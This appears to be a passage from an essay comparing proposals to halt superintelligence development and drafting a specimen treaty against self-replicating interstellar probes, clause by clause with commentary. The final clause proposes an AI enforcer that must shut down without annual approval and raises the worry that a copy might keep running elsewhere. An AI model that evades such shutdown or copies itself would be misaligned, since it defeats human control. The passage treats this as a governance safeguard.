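The signatories did not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met. Read strictly, the statement also doesn't require anyone to lift the prohibition once both are met, since the conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, cites the organisers' polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. If 64% were also the standard for public buy-in, 37% of the public could keep the prohibition in place. Leaving the conditions vague probably made it easier to collect signatures from people who disagree about almost everything else, but a treaty would need to be more precise.

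Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually to halt it until researchers have justified confidence that they can continue without risking catastrophe. They think this might take decades. They rate the halt as low-risk for war, misuse and loss of control, but medium-risk for locking in a bad outcome, the same rating they give to leaving AI companies mostly alone.

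The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ computer operations and require approval above 10²². Because better methods could make AI more capable without more computation, the treaty would also restrict some research. It would have no end date, but a country could withdraw on 12 months' notice.

Finke prefers a treaty that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke would also let a country withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, partly because the fastest-built leading data centre took that long to construct. Leaving the hardest question, when to relax the limits, until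 later might make the treaty easier to sign. But a country that wanted unrestricted development could reject every proposed condition until the treaty ended.

Limits on AI have an advantage over a ban on self-replicating probes, because governments can relax the limits gradually, while a probe launch is all or nothing. Governments could permit slightly larger systems, study the results and stop again if something went wrong, at least until a system became too powerful to stop.

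*The Long (Self-)Correction*, a forum essay, asks of an AI pause, "Pause until when, and for what purpose?" The usual answer is that researchers need time to make AI safe. The essay argues that humans aren't safe either, because they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, easy to manipulate, strongly motivated by status and unaware of how incompetent they are. Correcting these flaws could take a very long time and might not succeed.

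The purpose of a pause determines how it can end. If the aim is to make an AI system obey its operators, researchers can at least design tests for that. If the aim is to make humanity wise enough to build AI, people whose own judgement is in doubt have to decide whether the pause has succeeded, and a society that had become overconfident would be especially likely to conclude that it had.

In a reply to the essay, Ord agreed with much of this and described the correction as part of the long reflection. He would ideally allow thousands of years for it, and he is encouraged by the moral progress of the last three thousand, which happened without any formal structure. He doesn't want to create a formal structure now, because it might trap people in a mistake. He would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligent AI or spreading across the galaxy. But someone would have to enforce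 even a short list of delays, and that part of the process could not stay informal.

### A specimen clause on interstellar launches

A treaty article that combined the more promising of these ideas might read as follows.

> 1. No party may launch, or let anyone under its control launch, a spacecraft that will leave the solar system and can build a copy of itself.

Someone could evade the ban by splitting a factory between two spacecraft, so the drafters should add "alone or with others". They should also specify whether the ban covers ships with human crews, who might eventually build another ship. "Under its control" includes companies and off-world bases, but perhaps not a Martian colony that has declared independence.

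> 2. A party may launch a scientific spacecraft if inspectors from three other parties confirm that it cannot slow down at its destination.

A probe has to slow down to settle a planet, but not to photograph one. A fast probe would need so much fuel to brake that inspectors could learn a lot about whether it can stop by weighing it. A slow probe would need less fuel, so they would have to open it up. They would also need to rule out ways of braking without fuel. The parties should choose the inspectors by lot, because otherwise countries will ask their friends to do the inspections.

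> 3. The ban begins when anyone starts to build a launcher that can accelerate one gram to 1% of the speed of light, or on 1 January 2045, whichever is earlier.

Scientists have proposed using lasers to send gram-sized probes past nearby stars, so the ban might begin long before anyone could build a replicator. Starting early would do little harm, because the exemption covers such probes. The 2045 date guards against a launcher being built unnoticed, but it could be too late if AI speeds up technology enough.

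> 4. Each party must declare all such launchers and all machines that can copy themselves, and must admit other parties' inspectors at any time.

Governments would find such inspections harder to accept than those in Antarctica, since a powerful launcher could also fire at a city and armed forces would want to keep its details secret. The drafters would have to define "machines" carefully, because bacteria also copy themselves and a broad definition could open yoghurt factories to inspection.

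> 5. The ban lapses after 25 years unless the parties renew it for another 25. The first renewal needs a simple majority, the second 60%, the third 70% and each later one 80%.

If 65% of the parties always supported the ban, it would last for 75 years. A small majority could provide time for deliberation, but only an overwhelming one could keep the ban in place for centuries. The ban could still become permanent if nearly everyone grew used to it. Large countries would probably object to having the same voting power as small ones.

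> 6. If the ban lapses before the parties agree on how to share the stars, they will divide half of them by lot, in proportion to population, and leave the rest unclaimed for another century.

This is the least neutral line, because drawing it means assuming that countries may own stars and that their shares should be based on population. The drafters would also have to decide when to count the population and whether to include digital people. Later people could decide what to do with the unclaimed half, but someone would have to guard it.

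> 7. A launch that breaches the ban gives nobody a right to what the spacecraft reaches, and the other parties may use force to stop it.

Without this line, the settlers could claim protection under the minimal framework's ban on aggressive war. But a country could also use the line as an excuse to destroy a rival's scientific probe. Requiring a vote before any use of force would reduce that danger if the vote took less time than the launch.

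> 8. No party may withdraw while the ban is in force.

Many arms treaties let a country leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, as the United States did in 2002 with a treaty limiting missile defences. If a country could leave this ban on a few months' notice, it could prepare a launch during the notice period. Finke points out that, under the general law of treaties, countries usually can't withdraw from a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal, but there are exceptions, so it is safer to rule out withdrawal explicitly. Governments might accept having no exit for 25 years, but hardly any would accept it forever.

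> 9. Any AI system that enforces the ban may do nothing else, and must shut down unless two thirds of the parties approve its operation each year.

Just over a third of the parties could order the enforcer to shut down, but the ban would remain law and human inspectors could continue their work. The parties would still need to know that the enforcer had shut down and that no copy was running elsewhere. They should test this before putting it in charge of any launchers.
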